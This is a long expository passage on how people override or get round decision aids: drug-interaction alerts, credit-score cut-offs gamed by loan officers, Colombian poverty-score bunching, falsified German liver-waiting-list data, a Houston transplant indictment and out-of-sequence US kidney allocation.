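When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the hospital's software may display a warning, for example that the patient is allergic to the drug or that it interacts with another one. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, and usually overrides it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) puts the average override rate for drug-interaction alerts at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support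 systems* (2024), put it at 90%.

If a doctor obeys an alert and cancels the drug, nobody learns whether it would have harmed the patient. Researchers therefore usually ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's chart and judge whether an override was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The type of alert made a large difference, as these figures show from one of the studies, in which Nanji and colleagues examined outpatient care.

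| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and very few of the kidney ones.

The pattern also varies between hospitals. In another study in the review, reviewers approved of 87.5% of overrides of kidney-related alerts in intensive care. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, lists drug-allergy alerts among those that staff most often overrode inappropriately.

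Even doctors who override most alerts often have good reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides by each of the 62 primary-care prescribers with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. Many of the inappropriate ones put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin.

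### How false alarms hide true ones

In the two Saudi hospitals, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for inpatients, and staff overrode 95% of all alerts. Overriding can become a habit when there are so many warnings.

Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 alerts point to a real danger. A doctor who overrides all 1,000 without reading them will be right 950 times, and will save almost three hours if each alert takes ten seconds to read. Experience rarely corrects this habit, because most of the ignored dangers cause no visible harm. If one in ten does, the doctor sees 5 bad results in 1,000 overrides, and the other 995 seem to confirm that the alerts are useless.

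If 50 of 1,000 drug allergy alerts are real, a doctor who overrides them all is right 95% of the time, but one missed allergy can do more harm than hundreds of needless interruptions. A doctor who still read each alert could catch most of the 50 real dangers. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians overlook the true warnings too. This differs from distrusting a particular piece of advice, because a doctor who overrides automatically no longer forms a view about each warning.

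*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* provides some direct evidence that more alerts lead to less attention. Nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, and they overrode more alerts. However, the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and looked at a single point in time, so it cannot establish that the alerts were the cause. Busy wards might produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

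Frequent overriding does not prove alert fatigue. Staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate, because they already know about an exception, or because they have made a justified clinical decision, according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*.

It is also unclear how much patients would gain if doctors obeyed more of the current alerts. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) combined eight studies, mostly randomized trials, with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed what doctors prescribed, but the fall in harmful interactions could have been due to chance (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). Doctors may be overriding the alerts that would help, or most alerts may be of little use even when doctors obey them.

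### Which overrides improve decisions

Overrides tend to have the best results when, as in the broken-leg case, they rest on a specific fact that matters for the outcome and that the aid lacks or has wrong. An Allegheny call worker could see the family history that the score had missed. A doctor may know that a patient has already taken the same two drugs together without harm.

Access to more information is not enough, however. The weaker bail judges read the same kind of report as the stronger ones, but gave weight to noticeable details that predicted little. The hiring managers had interviews and résumés as well as the test, but their exceptions still tended to turn out badly. Unlike a judge who was uneasy about an out-of-state address, a call worker who saw a long history of neglect beside a low score had a specific reason to think the score was wrong.

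The reasons operators record often don't help separate good overrides from bad ones. In hospitals, one of the most common is "will monitor", which describes what the doctor plans to do but not why the warning is wrong for this patient.

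## Bank records of loan officers changing the data behind a credit score

One large European bank decided consumer loans by a computed rating alone. If the rating was too poor, the system rejected the application whatever the loan officer thought. Unlike bail judges, hiring managers and hospital doctors, the officers could not openly go against the decision aid, but they could change the customer's data and ask for a new rating.

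The bank's official systems kept only an officer's last attempt at scoring a loan application. A rarely used risk-management system kept every attempt, but most officers did not know this. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, used this archive to study 242,011 applications that 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. It let them see what officers had typed before the final entry, which is usually all that researchers studying false inputs can see.

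### Thirteen minutes in May

The rating ran from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and combined five scores. Four of them used facts that officers could not easily alter, such as the customer's age, credit-agency record and past dealings with the bank. The fifth, the financial score, used the income, living costs, assets and debts that the officer entered. Officers had to file supporting documents such as a salary certificate. The bank did not check every loan before granting it, but it later checked a random sample.

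On 4 May 2009, when the bank accepted only ratings of 11 or better, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan.

| Time | Monthly income | Debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejects |
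| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan granted |

Someone correcting a typing error would have no reason to enter €10,000, then €19,000, then €10,000 again. The officer may have been testing whether a smaller reduction would be enough. Anyone who opened the official file later would have seen only the last row.

### The jump in attempts

Few cases are this blatant, so Berg and colleagues looked for a pattern across all the applications. Until the end of 2008, the system accepted ratings of 14 or better. On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off to 11. The table shows the average number of attempts per application, grouped by the rating from the first attempt.

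| First rating | Attempts in 2008 (cut-off 14) | Attempts in 2009–10 (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

In 2008, the number of attempts rose slowly as ratings got worse, then jumped between 14 and 15. Riskier customers may have more complicated finances, which take more attempts to enter correctly. This could explain the slow rise but not the jump, because a customer rated 15 is only slightly riskier than one rated 14. The only thing known to change abruptly between the two ratings is whether the officer can make the loan.

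The jump in attempts moved with the cut-off. A first rating of 12 was a pass in 2008 but a fail after the change, and officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts for customers with that rating. They made fewer attempts than before for customers first rated 15, presumably because these customers now had to climb four notches instead of one. The recession can't easily explain changes in opposite directions, and the figures for ratings 1 to 10 barely changed.

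Berg and colleagues' figures imply that about 35,400 applications failed at the first attempt and that only about 5,600 of these (16%) had passed by the last attempt. Almost all the improvement came from the financial score, while the four scores that officers could not easily influence hardly changed.

### Correction or manipulation

The jump alone does not prove dishonesty. An officer has good reason to look for mistakes in the data when a customer has just been turned down, but not when the application has passed. To separate honest correction from manipulation, Berg and colleagues looked at which loans later defaulted. If officers had only corrected mistakes, a loan that took five attempts should be no riskier than a loan with the same final rating that took one. If they had falsified the data, the loan that took five attempts should be riskier.

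| Final rating | Period | Default within a year, one or two attempts | Default within a year, more than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2008 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 14 (cut-off) | 2008 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 2009–10 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 11 (cut-off) | 2009–10 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

Loans that took more than two scoring attempts defaulted clearly more often only if their final rating was exactly at the cut-off. In 2008, when a rating of 11 was well within the cut-off, the gap in default rates at that rating was small enough to be due to chance. After 11 became the worst acceptable rating, the gap roughly doubled and was too large to be easily explained by chance. If the gap arose because customers with muddled finances need more attempts and default more often, it should appear at every rating.

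The extra defaults also show that officers did not, on average, have private information good enough to push only sound borrowers over the line.

The gap probably understates how risky the falsified loans were, because some loans with more than two attempts must have involved honest corrections. If half of those at rating 11 did, and they defaulted at the ordinary 7.8%, the other half must have defaulted at about 12.4% to produce the observed average of 10.1%.

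Berg and colleagues also estimated the relationship between the number of attempts and default across 109,787 of the 116,969 loans that the bank granted, adjusting for the final rating and for differences between customers, loans and officers. An increase of one standard deviation, from one attempt to 2.63, was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. That is 12% to 16% of the average rate of 2.5%, although their introduction gives 10% to 15%.

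Other details point to manipulation. Defaults were more common when the officer made the attempts in quick succession, which leaves little time to check anything with the customer. They were also more common when the officer had reduced the customer's recorded debts or costs, while increases in recorded income or assets made no detectable difference. An officer who raises a customer's income needs a document to support the new figure, but can hide a debt by leaving it out.

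Counting attempts misses some manipulation, because a practised officer may need only one or two to get the rating they want. Loans granted by officers who had used the system heavily in the previous three months defaulted more often, even after adjusting for the number of attempts on each loan. Berg and colleagues suggest that these officers had become more efficient at manipulating the rating.

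*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the research, describes manipulation as widespread across loan officers. It estimates that the bank's incentives lowered its return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 1.5 percentage points.

### What the officers stood to gain

Loan officers would change data mainly for customers who narrowly fail, whether they doubt the score or want a bonus. The jump at the cut-off is therefore good evidence of manipulation but little evidence of its motive.

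The bank's pay scheme gives a better indication of why officers changed the data. Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a rating by one notch, so officers gained mainly by getting customers past the cut-off. The bank also ranked officers against each other every week. When it tightened the cut-off, fewer customers qualified, but it left the officers' sales targets unchanged.

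Officers' behaviour fits these incentives. They made more attempts for larger loans, which paid larger fees. The 2020 version also reports that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year, when they had little time left to reach an annual target. Doubt about the credit score does not obviously explain this timing.

Officers also made fewer attempts for customers who already had an account or loan with the bank. If officers had changed the data mainly because of private information, one might expect more attempts for these customers, whom they probably knew best. But much of an existing customer's rating came from account records that officers could not edit, which would also explain the difference.

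Some officers may have wanted the bonus and also believed that the system was too strict, since people who earn money by getting round a rule have a reason to think badly of it. All the officers worked under the same bonus scheme, so the study cannot show what they would have done without it.

### A bank that changed its officers' pay

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a 2005 pilot in which an American bank changed how it paid some of its loan officers. The pilot took place in the bank's New England division, which had more than 130 small-business loan officers. About half of them kept a fixed salary. The others received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus depended on the value of the loans they made, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions.

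The bank assigned loan officers to two groups based on which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. The assignment was not random, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans the year before.

The bank had hoped the bonus would bring in new customers. The number and quality of applications did not detectably change, but officers on the bonus approved about 31% more loans, and their loans were about 15% larger. They lent more than the customer had asked for in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% for officers on a salary. Default rates rose by 24%, and the bank ended the pilot early in 2006.

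The approved borrowers' credit scores and other recorded facts were no worse than before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers ignored unfavourable soft information, meaning what they learned about a business from interviews and other sources that don't give a standard number. Officers on the bonus gave credit scores about twice as much weight as other officers did when deciding whether to approve an application. They followed the numbers more closely and made worse loans, because the numbers left out warnings that they had previously acted on.

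The experiment supports self-interest as a motive, since changing the officers' pay changed their decisions and nothing suggests that their opinion of credit scores had changed. But it is not evidence that bonuses cause officers to falsify data, because these officers had wide discretion over approvals and could make a doubtful loan without altering any figures.

### Bunching in Colombia's poverty scores

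False inputs can also leave a trace in the scores. If many people have scores near a cut-off and nobody manipulates them, roughly equal numbers should fall just above and just below it. Suppose about 1,000 families should score 47 and about 1,000 should score 48, but the records contain 1,300 and 700. If 47 is the highest score that qualifies for a benefit, somebody has probably lowered the scores of about 300 families. Economists call this pile-up on the favourable side "bunching".

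Colombia used a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to determine who could receive subsidized health insurance, and urban families qualified at 47 or below. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, while municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the answers. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

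In the early years, the distribution of scores showed no clear break at the cut-off of 47. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, many more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no benefits attached, showed no such break. Camacho and Conover also checked whether municipalities had become better at finding poor families, but the share of interviews in poor neighbourhoods had stayed about the same.

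They then recomputed the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the scores on file, and the recomputed scores also had a break at 47. As at the European bank, loan officers had therefore cheated mostly by changing the answers rather than the score itself.

Bunching could result from families hiding possessions from interviewers, or from interviewers and officials altering the forms later. However, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. Their records all listed the same supervisor and data-entry clerk, a score of 31, and identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Families could hardly have arranged this themselves.

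A test for bunching at 47 would have missed these 45,000 people, because their invented answers gave them scores 16 points lower than necessary. Camacho and Conover found them by searching for families with almost identical answers in the same place and month. They identified about 415,000 suspicious records, 97% of which had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

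The motive was probably to win votes. The break at 47 was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, where each additional vote mattered more. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another post later. Officials may also have felt sorry for families just above the line, though it is unclear why sympathy would depend on how close the last election was.

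### From overrides to inputs

The European bank's records suggest a broader hypothesis that when an organization forbids overrides, staff use some of their discretion to change the inputs instead. Judges and hiring managers often make decisions worse by overriding an aid, which is a reason to ban overrides. But if operators respond by falsifying data, the organization keeps many of the bad decisions and loses the record of who disagreed with the aid.

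The 2009 tightening of the cut-off partly supports this. In 2008, officers could decide whether to go ahead with a customer rated 12. In 2009 they lost that choice, and attempts for these customers rose at once. But the bank never allowed officers to override a rejection during the study, so it is unknown how many would have done so openly.

In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) examined 10,568 ratings by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks that used the same rating model for small businesses. The officers answered seven questions that called for judgment, such as how good a firm's management was. They could then override the computed rating if they gave reasons in a report. Just over three-quarters of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer who was not paid for lending volume.

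Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they needed approval, and credit officers lowered some of these ratings. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that were hardest to observe and least likely to be corrected. They seem to have used their discretion where control was weakest. But at five of the six banks, either nearly all or almost none of the ratings needed approval, so other differences between the banks may explain part of the result.

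Taking authority away from loan officers does not always lead to more manipulation. Brown and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Mosk in which officers manipulated information less after losing the power to decide. The managers who took over had goals similar to the officers', so the officers may have had less reason to mislead them.

Who exercises discretion may matter as much as how much discretion there is. Berg (2014, *Playing the devil's advocate*) studied about 76,000 mortgage applications at a European bank where loan officers could approve safer loans alone but needed a risk manager's consent for riskier ones. The risk managers had a fixed salary and the job of limiting defaults. Their involvement cut the default rate by more than half for loans near the threshold for needing consent. Some officers may have changed the data to avoid this review, so Berg also grouped applications by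 whether the officer's first entries would have required review. The effect was only slightly smaller.

A bank could also use records of first and last entries to test the hypothesis directly. It would randomly divide its branches into two groups with the same cut-off and pay. Only officers in one group could override a rejection, and they would have to record a reason. Investigators would then compare the entries with the customers' documents, because a count of attempts also includes honest corrections.

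Suppose that officers who are allowed to override the credit score do so for 10 of every 100 rejected applications and falsify the data for another 2. If officers who are banned from overriding also falsify 2, the ban hasn't led to more falsification. If they falsify about 12, they have replaced all the overrides with false entries, and if they falsify 5, they have replaced about three in ten. Comparing defaults in the two groups would show whether the ban had made lending more accurate overall.

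To learn why officers falsify data, the bank could put half the branches in each group on a fixed salary. Any falsification that remained without the bonus would have another cause, such as distrust of the score or sympathy for the customer. If officers who had seen good evidence of the score's accuracy falsified less, distrust would be the more likely cause.

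## Organ allocation: falsified patient data and skipped waiting lists

The European bank's loan officers could change the data behind a score but could not overrule the score. In organ allocation, hospitals enter the patient data behind the ranking, and a separate organization offers each organ and can overrule the ranking. Some German hospitals falsified data to move their own patients up the liver waiting list. In the United States, the organizations that offer organs have increasingly passed over the patients at the top of the list.

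### How one false entry changes a liver score

The original MELD formula used three blood values: bilirubin and creatinine, both in milligrams per decilitre, and the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. With ln for the natural logarithm, the score is

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

Researchers developed the score in 2001, and OPTN made it part of American allocation policy in 2002. Germany followed in December 2006.

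Suppose a patient has a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0. Bilirubin contributes 4.2 points and the INR 4.5. Creatinine contributes nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Adding the constant gives 15.1, which rounds to 15.

Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can still have a low creatinine reading. MSD Manuals' *MELD Score for End-Stage Liver Disease* explains that the MELD formula corrects for this by setting creatinine to 4.0 after recent dialysis. Eurotransplant's reMELD-Na uses 2.5 instead. Under the MELD formula, falsely reporting dialysis for a patient with a creatinine of 1.0 adds 9.57 × ln(4), or 13.3 points, which would raise a score of 15 to 28.

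Other false entries would have to be much more extreme to gain as much. The INR would have to go from 1.5 to 4.9, or bilirubin from 3 to about 100. The laboratory would also have its own record of the true values.

RxToDose's *MELD Score Calculator* puts the risk of dying within three months at 6.0% for scores from 10 to 19 and 19.6% for scores from 20 to 29. Suppose 100 livers go to patients whose true score is 15 but whose records show 28, instead of to 100 patients whose true score is 28. If no other livers arrive in time, about 20 of the patients who missed out will die within three months. If they had received the livers, about 6 of the patients with a true score of 15 would have died instead. On these rough assumptions, the false entries cause 14 more deaths, but nobody could say which of the 20 patients would have lived if the records had been accurate.

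The current American formula caps creatinine at 3.0, according to RxToDose, and OPTN's *MELD calculator* still includes the dialysis question. For a patient with a creatinine of 1.0 and normal albumin, falsely reporting dialysis would now add about 12 points instead of 13.

### Göttingen and the German audits

In July 2012 it became public that the university hospital in Göttingen had manipulated the charts of liver patients. *The Silence of Organizations* (Zeier, 2021) gives the first count as 25 cases. Prosecutors later focused on 26 of the 91 cases from 2010 and 2011. They accused two doctors of manipulating charts so that patients would get livers early. Attention soon spread to a second hospital, in Regensburg. Rumours of such practices had circulated at the German transplant society's annual meetings for a year or two.

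Many patients had little chance of getting a liver if their data were reported truthfully. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that in September 2010 the average score at standard allocation in Germany was 34. A patient with a bilirubin of 6, an INR of 2.0 and a creatinine of 1.0 would have scored 21. A false report of dialysis would have raised that score to 34.

The German Medical Association then audited every transplant centre in the country. In 2013 its auditors reported serious violations, including false reports of dialysis, at 4 of 24 liver programs. These were in Göttingen, Leipzig and Münster, and at one of Munich's two university hospitals. The audits also covered kidney, pancreas, heart and lung programs, and Zeier writes that they found deviations in the heart and lung programs.

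Prosecutors charged the main Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter, arguing that patients pushed down the list by the false entries could have died for lack of a liver. The regional court acquitted the surgeon in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. The false reports had broken the allocation rules, but no law at the time specifically made them a crime, and the courts did not find that the surgeon had intended anyone's death. In 2013, parliament made it a crime to report false data about patients on a waiting list.

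Before 2012, treating doctors could enter patient data in Eurotransplant's database, and Zeier reports that no outside body checked them. Treating doctors no longer have access. In most centres only transplant coordinators enter the data, several people share responsibility for each listing, and the German Medical Association runs a permanent system of inspections. But coordinators work for the same hospital as the doctors, so this separation protects the data only if a coordinator can safely refuse a senior surgeon.

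### Why the doctors did it

Zeier, who heads the kidney department at Heidelberg's university hospital, considers the shortage of organs the most important of several causes of manipulation. In 2019 more than 9,000 German patients were registered for a transplant and 3,538 received one. Doctors who care every day for people close to death are under great pressure to find them an organ, and Zeier expects manipulation would vanish if there were enough organs.

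Competition added to the pressure, because a large transplant program brings a hospital prestige, research funding and talented staff, and advances the careers of the people who run it. Hierarchy helped keep the falsification quiet. Zeier cites research by Markus Pohlmann's team, which found that staff tended to follow their department head's instructions over official guidelines. When the head of a program entered the data, the others did not dare report deviations, and few outsiders knew enough to notice them.

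According to Zeier, it was usually impossible to show that surgeons, physicians or clinics had gained financially, and payments for a transplant barely cover its cost. They could still have acted out of self-interest, because careers and reputations depend on the number of transplants. Zeier also points out that a program has to pay for its core staff and equipment however few patients it treats, so each extra transplant makes the program more economical.

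Doctors also doubted the rule that the sickest patients go first. A patient who would do well with a new liver may have to wait until they are sicker and the operation is less promising. The problem grew as organs became scarcer. Ritschl found in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality* that the median MELD score at transplantation rose from 17 before Germany adopted MELD to 28 in 2015.

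This doubt is a disagreement with the goal, one of the four possible motives for departing from a decision aid. Zeier calls the score an excellent measure of how ill patients are, and the causes in this account do not include a belief that it was inaccurate.

It is hard to tell how much the objection to the rule mattered. False reports of dialysis moved healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, as a critic of the rule would want. But doctors could alter only their own patients' data, so the reports also helped those patients, which an ambitious or compassionate surgeon would want whatever they thought of the rule. A junior doctor following orders may have had no opinion about it.

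### Did the scandal reduce donations?

*The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that the number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell from 15.5 per million inhabitants in 2010 to 9.3 per million in 2017. The decline seems to have started before the scandal that many people blame for it. Ritschl's figures fit the scandal explanation better, since they show a stable rate of around 14 per million from 2006 to 2011 and a considerable decline only afterwards.

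*Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* gives another reason to doubt that lost public trust caused the decline in donations. Official surveys found that public support for donation stayed high, and the number of people carrying a donor card almost doubled within a decade. If the public had lost trust, both should have fallen. The decline could instead come from hospitals failing to recognize potential donors.

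The same paper reports that kidney donations from deceased donors fell by 40%, from 2,272 to 1,364, while those from living donors fell only from 665 to 557. A loss of trust could explain the difference, because living donors usually choose the recipient and so have no reason to worry about a corrupt waiting list. Hospitals overlooking potential deceased donors could explain it equally well, because living donors come forward themselves.

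Even a small effect of the scandal on donation would matter. Germany had 797 deceased donors in 2017 and would have had about 1,330 at the 2010 rate. If the scandal caused only a tenth of that shortfall, it reduced the number of donors by about 50 in that year alone, twice the number of manipulated cases first reported in Göttingen. One donor can provide organs for several people.

### The Houston indictment

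In a Texas case, a surgeon allegedly made false entries that had the opposite effect, keeping the surgeon's own patients from getting livers. In January 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the former director of abdominal transplantation at Memorial Hermann, a large Houston hospital, on five counts of making false statements in health care matters. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas alleges in *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records* that the entries made patients "functionally ineligible" for a donated liver, and that the patients, their families and other members of the care team did not know.

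The alleged method was to alter a patient's donor criteria while leaving the MELD score unchanged. Hospitals record which donors they would accept for each patient, and the matching software leaves the patient out when a donor does not meet these criteria. A patient with impossible criteria could have the highest score in the country and never receive an offer. Law & Crime reports that the program's records once listed a toddler weighing 300 pounds as the required donor.

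Newsday reports that the indictment covers five patients between March 2023 and March 2024. One was ineligible for offers for about 149 days and died in February 2024. Another was ineligible for about 69 days and died during transplant surgery. A third, who urgently needed a liver, died two days after the surgeon allegedly entered false criteria. The other two went to other hospitals and received successful transplants. Even without the entries, some of the patients might have received no suitable offer or might not have survived an operation, so these outcomes do not show that the entries caused the deaths.

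The surgeon pleaded not guilty. According to KPRC's *Memorial Hermann physician accused of falsifying records to deny patients life-saving care* (2026), the defence lawyer said that everything the surgeon did was lawful and in good faith, and that the prosecution misunderstands the medicine. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026) reports that, in a May motion, the defence acknowledged changes to the acceptance criteria of all five patients. The defence said that the patients were too ill for surgery at the time and that the surgeon kept them on the active list until their health improved, in line with guidance from the COVID-19 pandemic.

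The charges were still pending on 18 August 2026, and the surgeon was due back in court that Thursday, according to *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026).

Newsday reports that neither the indictment nor the prosecutors' announcement included a motive, so the allegation is not evidence that the surgeon distrusted the allocation system. The defence's account does not involve such distrust either. The defence says the surgeon accepted how urgently the patients needed livers but had medical reasons not to operate yet. A surgeon with such reasons can decline an offer or mark the patient as temporarily inactive, which other staff can see. The defence will therefore have to explain why it was acceptable to change the donor criteria instead.

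### Skipping patients on the list

American organ procurement organizations, which offer donated organs to hospitals, have openly departed from the match run. Wilkerson's *AOOS Workgroup Update* (2025) reports that allocation out of sequence rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024.

Most of the research concerns kidneys, for which patients are ranked mainly by how long they have waited. Mohan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*, found that the number of kidneys placed out of sequence rose from 340 (2.3%) in 2020 to 2,931 (15.8%) in 2023. By then, 91% of procurement organizations were placing kidneys this way. A small number of transplant centres received a third of these kidneys.

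Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, report that 4,595 kidneys were transplanted out of waiting-list order in 2024, or 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors. They also measured how far down the list organizations went before skipping patients. Organizations enter a code beside each patient they skip, so the first such code marks where they left the order. The median place of that first code was 466 in 2020 and 29 in 2024.

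Once the organization stops following the waiting list, it offers the kidney to a transplant centre it considers likely to accept. That centre can give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their priority. The centres that were skipped may never learn that a kidney was available.

### Two kidneys from the same donor

Organizations say they skip patients because some kidneys are hard to place. To test this, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors where the organization followed the waiting list for one kidney but not the other. A donor's two kidneys are usually of similar quality, so quality alone should not explain why only one was allocated out of order.

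| | Kidney that followed the list | Kidney out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's place on the list (median) | 9 | 462 |
| Years on dialysis, if any (median) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplant before any dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree or higher | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Hours in cold storage (median) | 19.4 | 24.1 |

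The people who benefited from the skipping had typically spent two fewer years on dialysis, and they were more often white or Asian, male and privately insured. Skipping did not give everyone further down the list an equal chance, as a lottery would have. The table compares the recipients of the two kidneys, so it only indirectly describes the people whom organizations passed over.

Recipients of the out-of-sequence kidneys did not clearly live longer than other recipients. After Yu and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age, diabetes and insurance, the death rate was 16% lower among those who received out-of-sequence kidneys, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 30% lower to 2% higher. The rate of transplant failure showed no clear difference either. The researchers did not adjust for years on dialysis, so even a real advantage might only mean that healthier people had received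 the out-of-sequence kidneys.

### Does skipping save organs?

There is a serious argument for skipping people on the waiting list. A kidney deteriorates in cold storage, and hundreds of refusals can take so long that no one will accept it. The match run ranks patients by their claim to a kidney, with little regard for whether their hospitals will accept the one on offer. An organization that knows which hospitals take imperfect kidneys could use that private information to place a kidney that would otherwise be thrown away.

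Mohan and colleagues found that skipping patients on the waiting list had no appreciable effect on the share of kidneys that hospitals used. If most of the kidneys given out of sequence would otherwise have gone to waste, that share should have risen considerably, because they made up about one in six transplants in 2023. The researchers also found that 41% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were in the better half by the standard measure of quality.

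The lack of improvement does not prove that skipping had no benefit, because other changes may have hidden one. Yu and colleagues mention that a 2021 revision of the kidney rules made allocation more complicated. If the revision would otherwise have led hospitals to discard more kidneys, skipping could have prevented losses even without an overall improvement.

The paired kidneys give more direct evidence. Organizations usually began skipping patients long before a kidney had passed the first 100 places on the list, the common definition of hard to place. When they left the list that early, centres' recorded reasons for refusal more often concerned the patient, such as a bad immune match, than when they left it later. In 2024 only 14.8% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to the centre that had accepted the donor's other kidney, although that centre was clearly willing to use the donor's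 organs. The out-of-sequence kidneys also travelled further.

Some of this has innocent explanations. A centre that accepts one doubtful kidney may not want to risk a second. Damage to one kidney could also explain some cases, but the national data do not record it. The results also suggest that anatomy played a part. Right kidneys made up 58% of those that went out of sequence and 42% of those that followed the list, when about half of each group would be expected if anatomy made no difference. Surgeons often prefer the left kidney because its longer vein is easier to connect.

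The comparison also covers only 38% of the out-of-sequence kidneys. For the rest, either both of the donor's kidneys went out of sequence or hospitals transplanted only one. These donors' kidneys tended to be of lower quality, so skipping patients may have saved them more often. The evidence shows that organizations often skip patients when there is little sign that the organ is at risk, but it does not rule out that skipping saves some organs.

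When procurement organizations skip patients on the waiting list, their motives probably have little to do with distrust of the ranking's accuracy. Regulators judge these organizations partly by how many of their organs hospitals transplant, which rewards placing organs quickly and with certainty. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) points to established relationships between particular organizations and centres, which are not always near each other. Its co-author Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon, says workarounds are almost inevitable when outside pressures don't match shared goals, but adds that there is very little debate about the need for some kind of rescue route. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a New York Times investigation that attributes part of the increase in skipping to favouritism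 and convenience.

Transplant centres can also pass over their own patients without anyone recording an out-of-sequence allocation. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* explains that a centre whose patients fill the top of the match run can decline a kidney for the first few and accept it for someone further down. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* calls this "list diving" and notes that OPTN does not track whether such choices were medically necessary. Many of these choices may be sound, but the national figures for skipping also leave out the unjustified ones.

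### The federal response

In February 2025 the US health secretary ordered the transplant network to deal with organ allocation out of sequence. The network responded with plans for clearer policies and better enforcement (OPTN, 2025). HRSA set up a working group that July and launched a public dashboard in August. It also directed the network to pause related work on a new allocation system until the network had corrected the problem, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review*.

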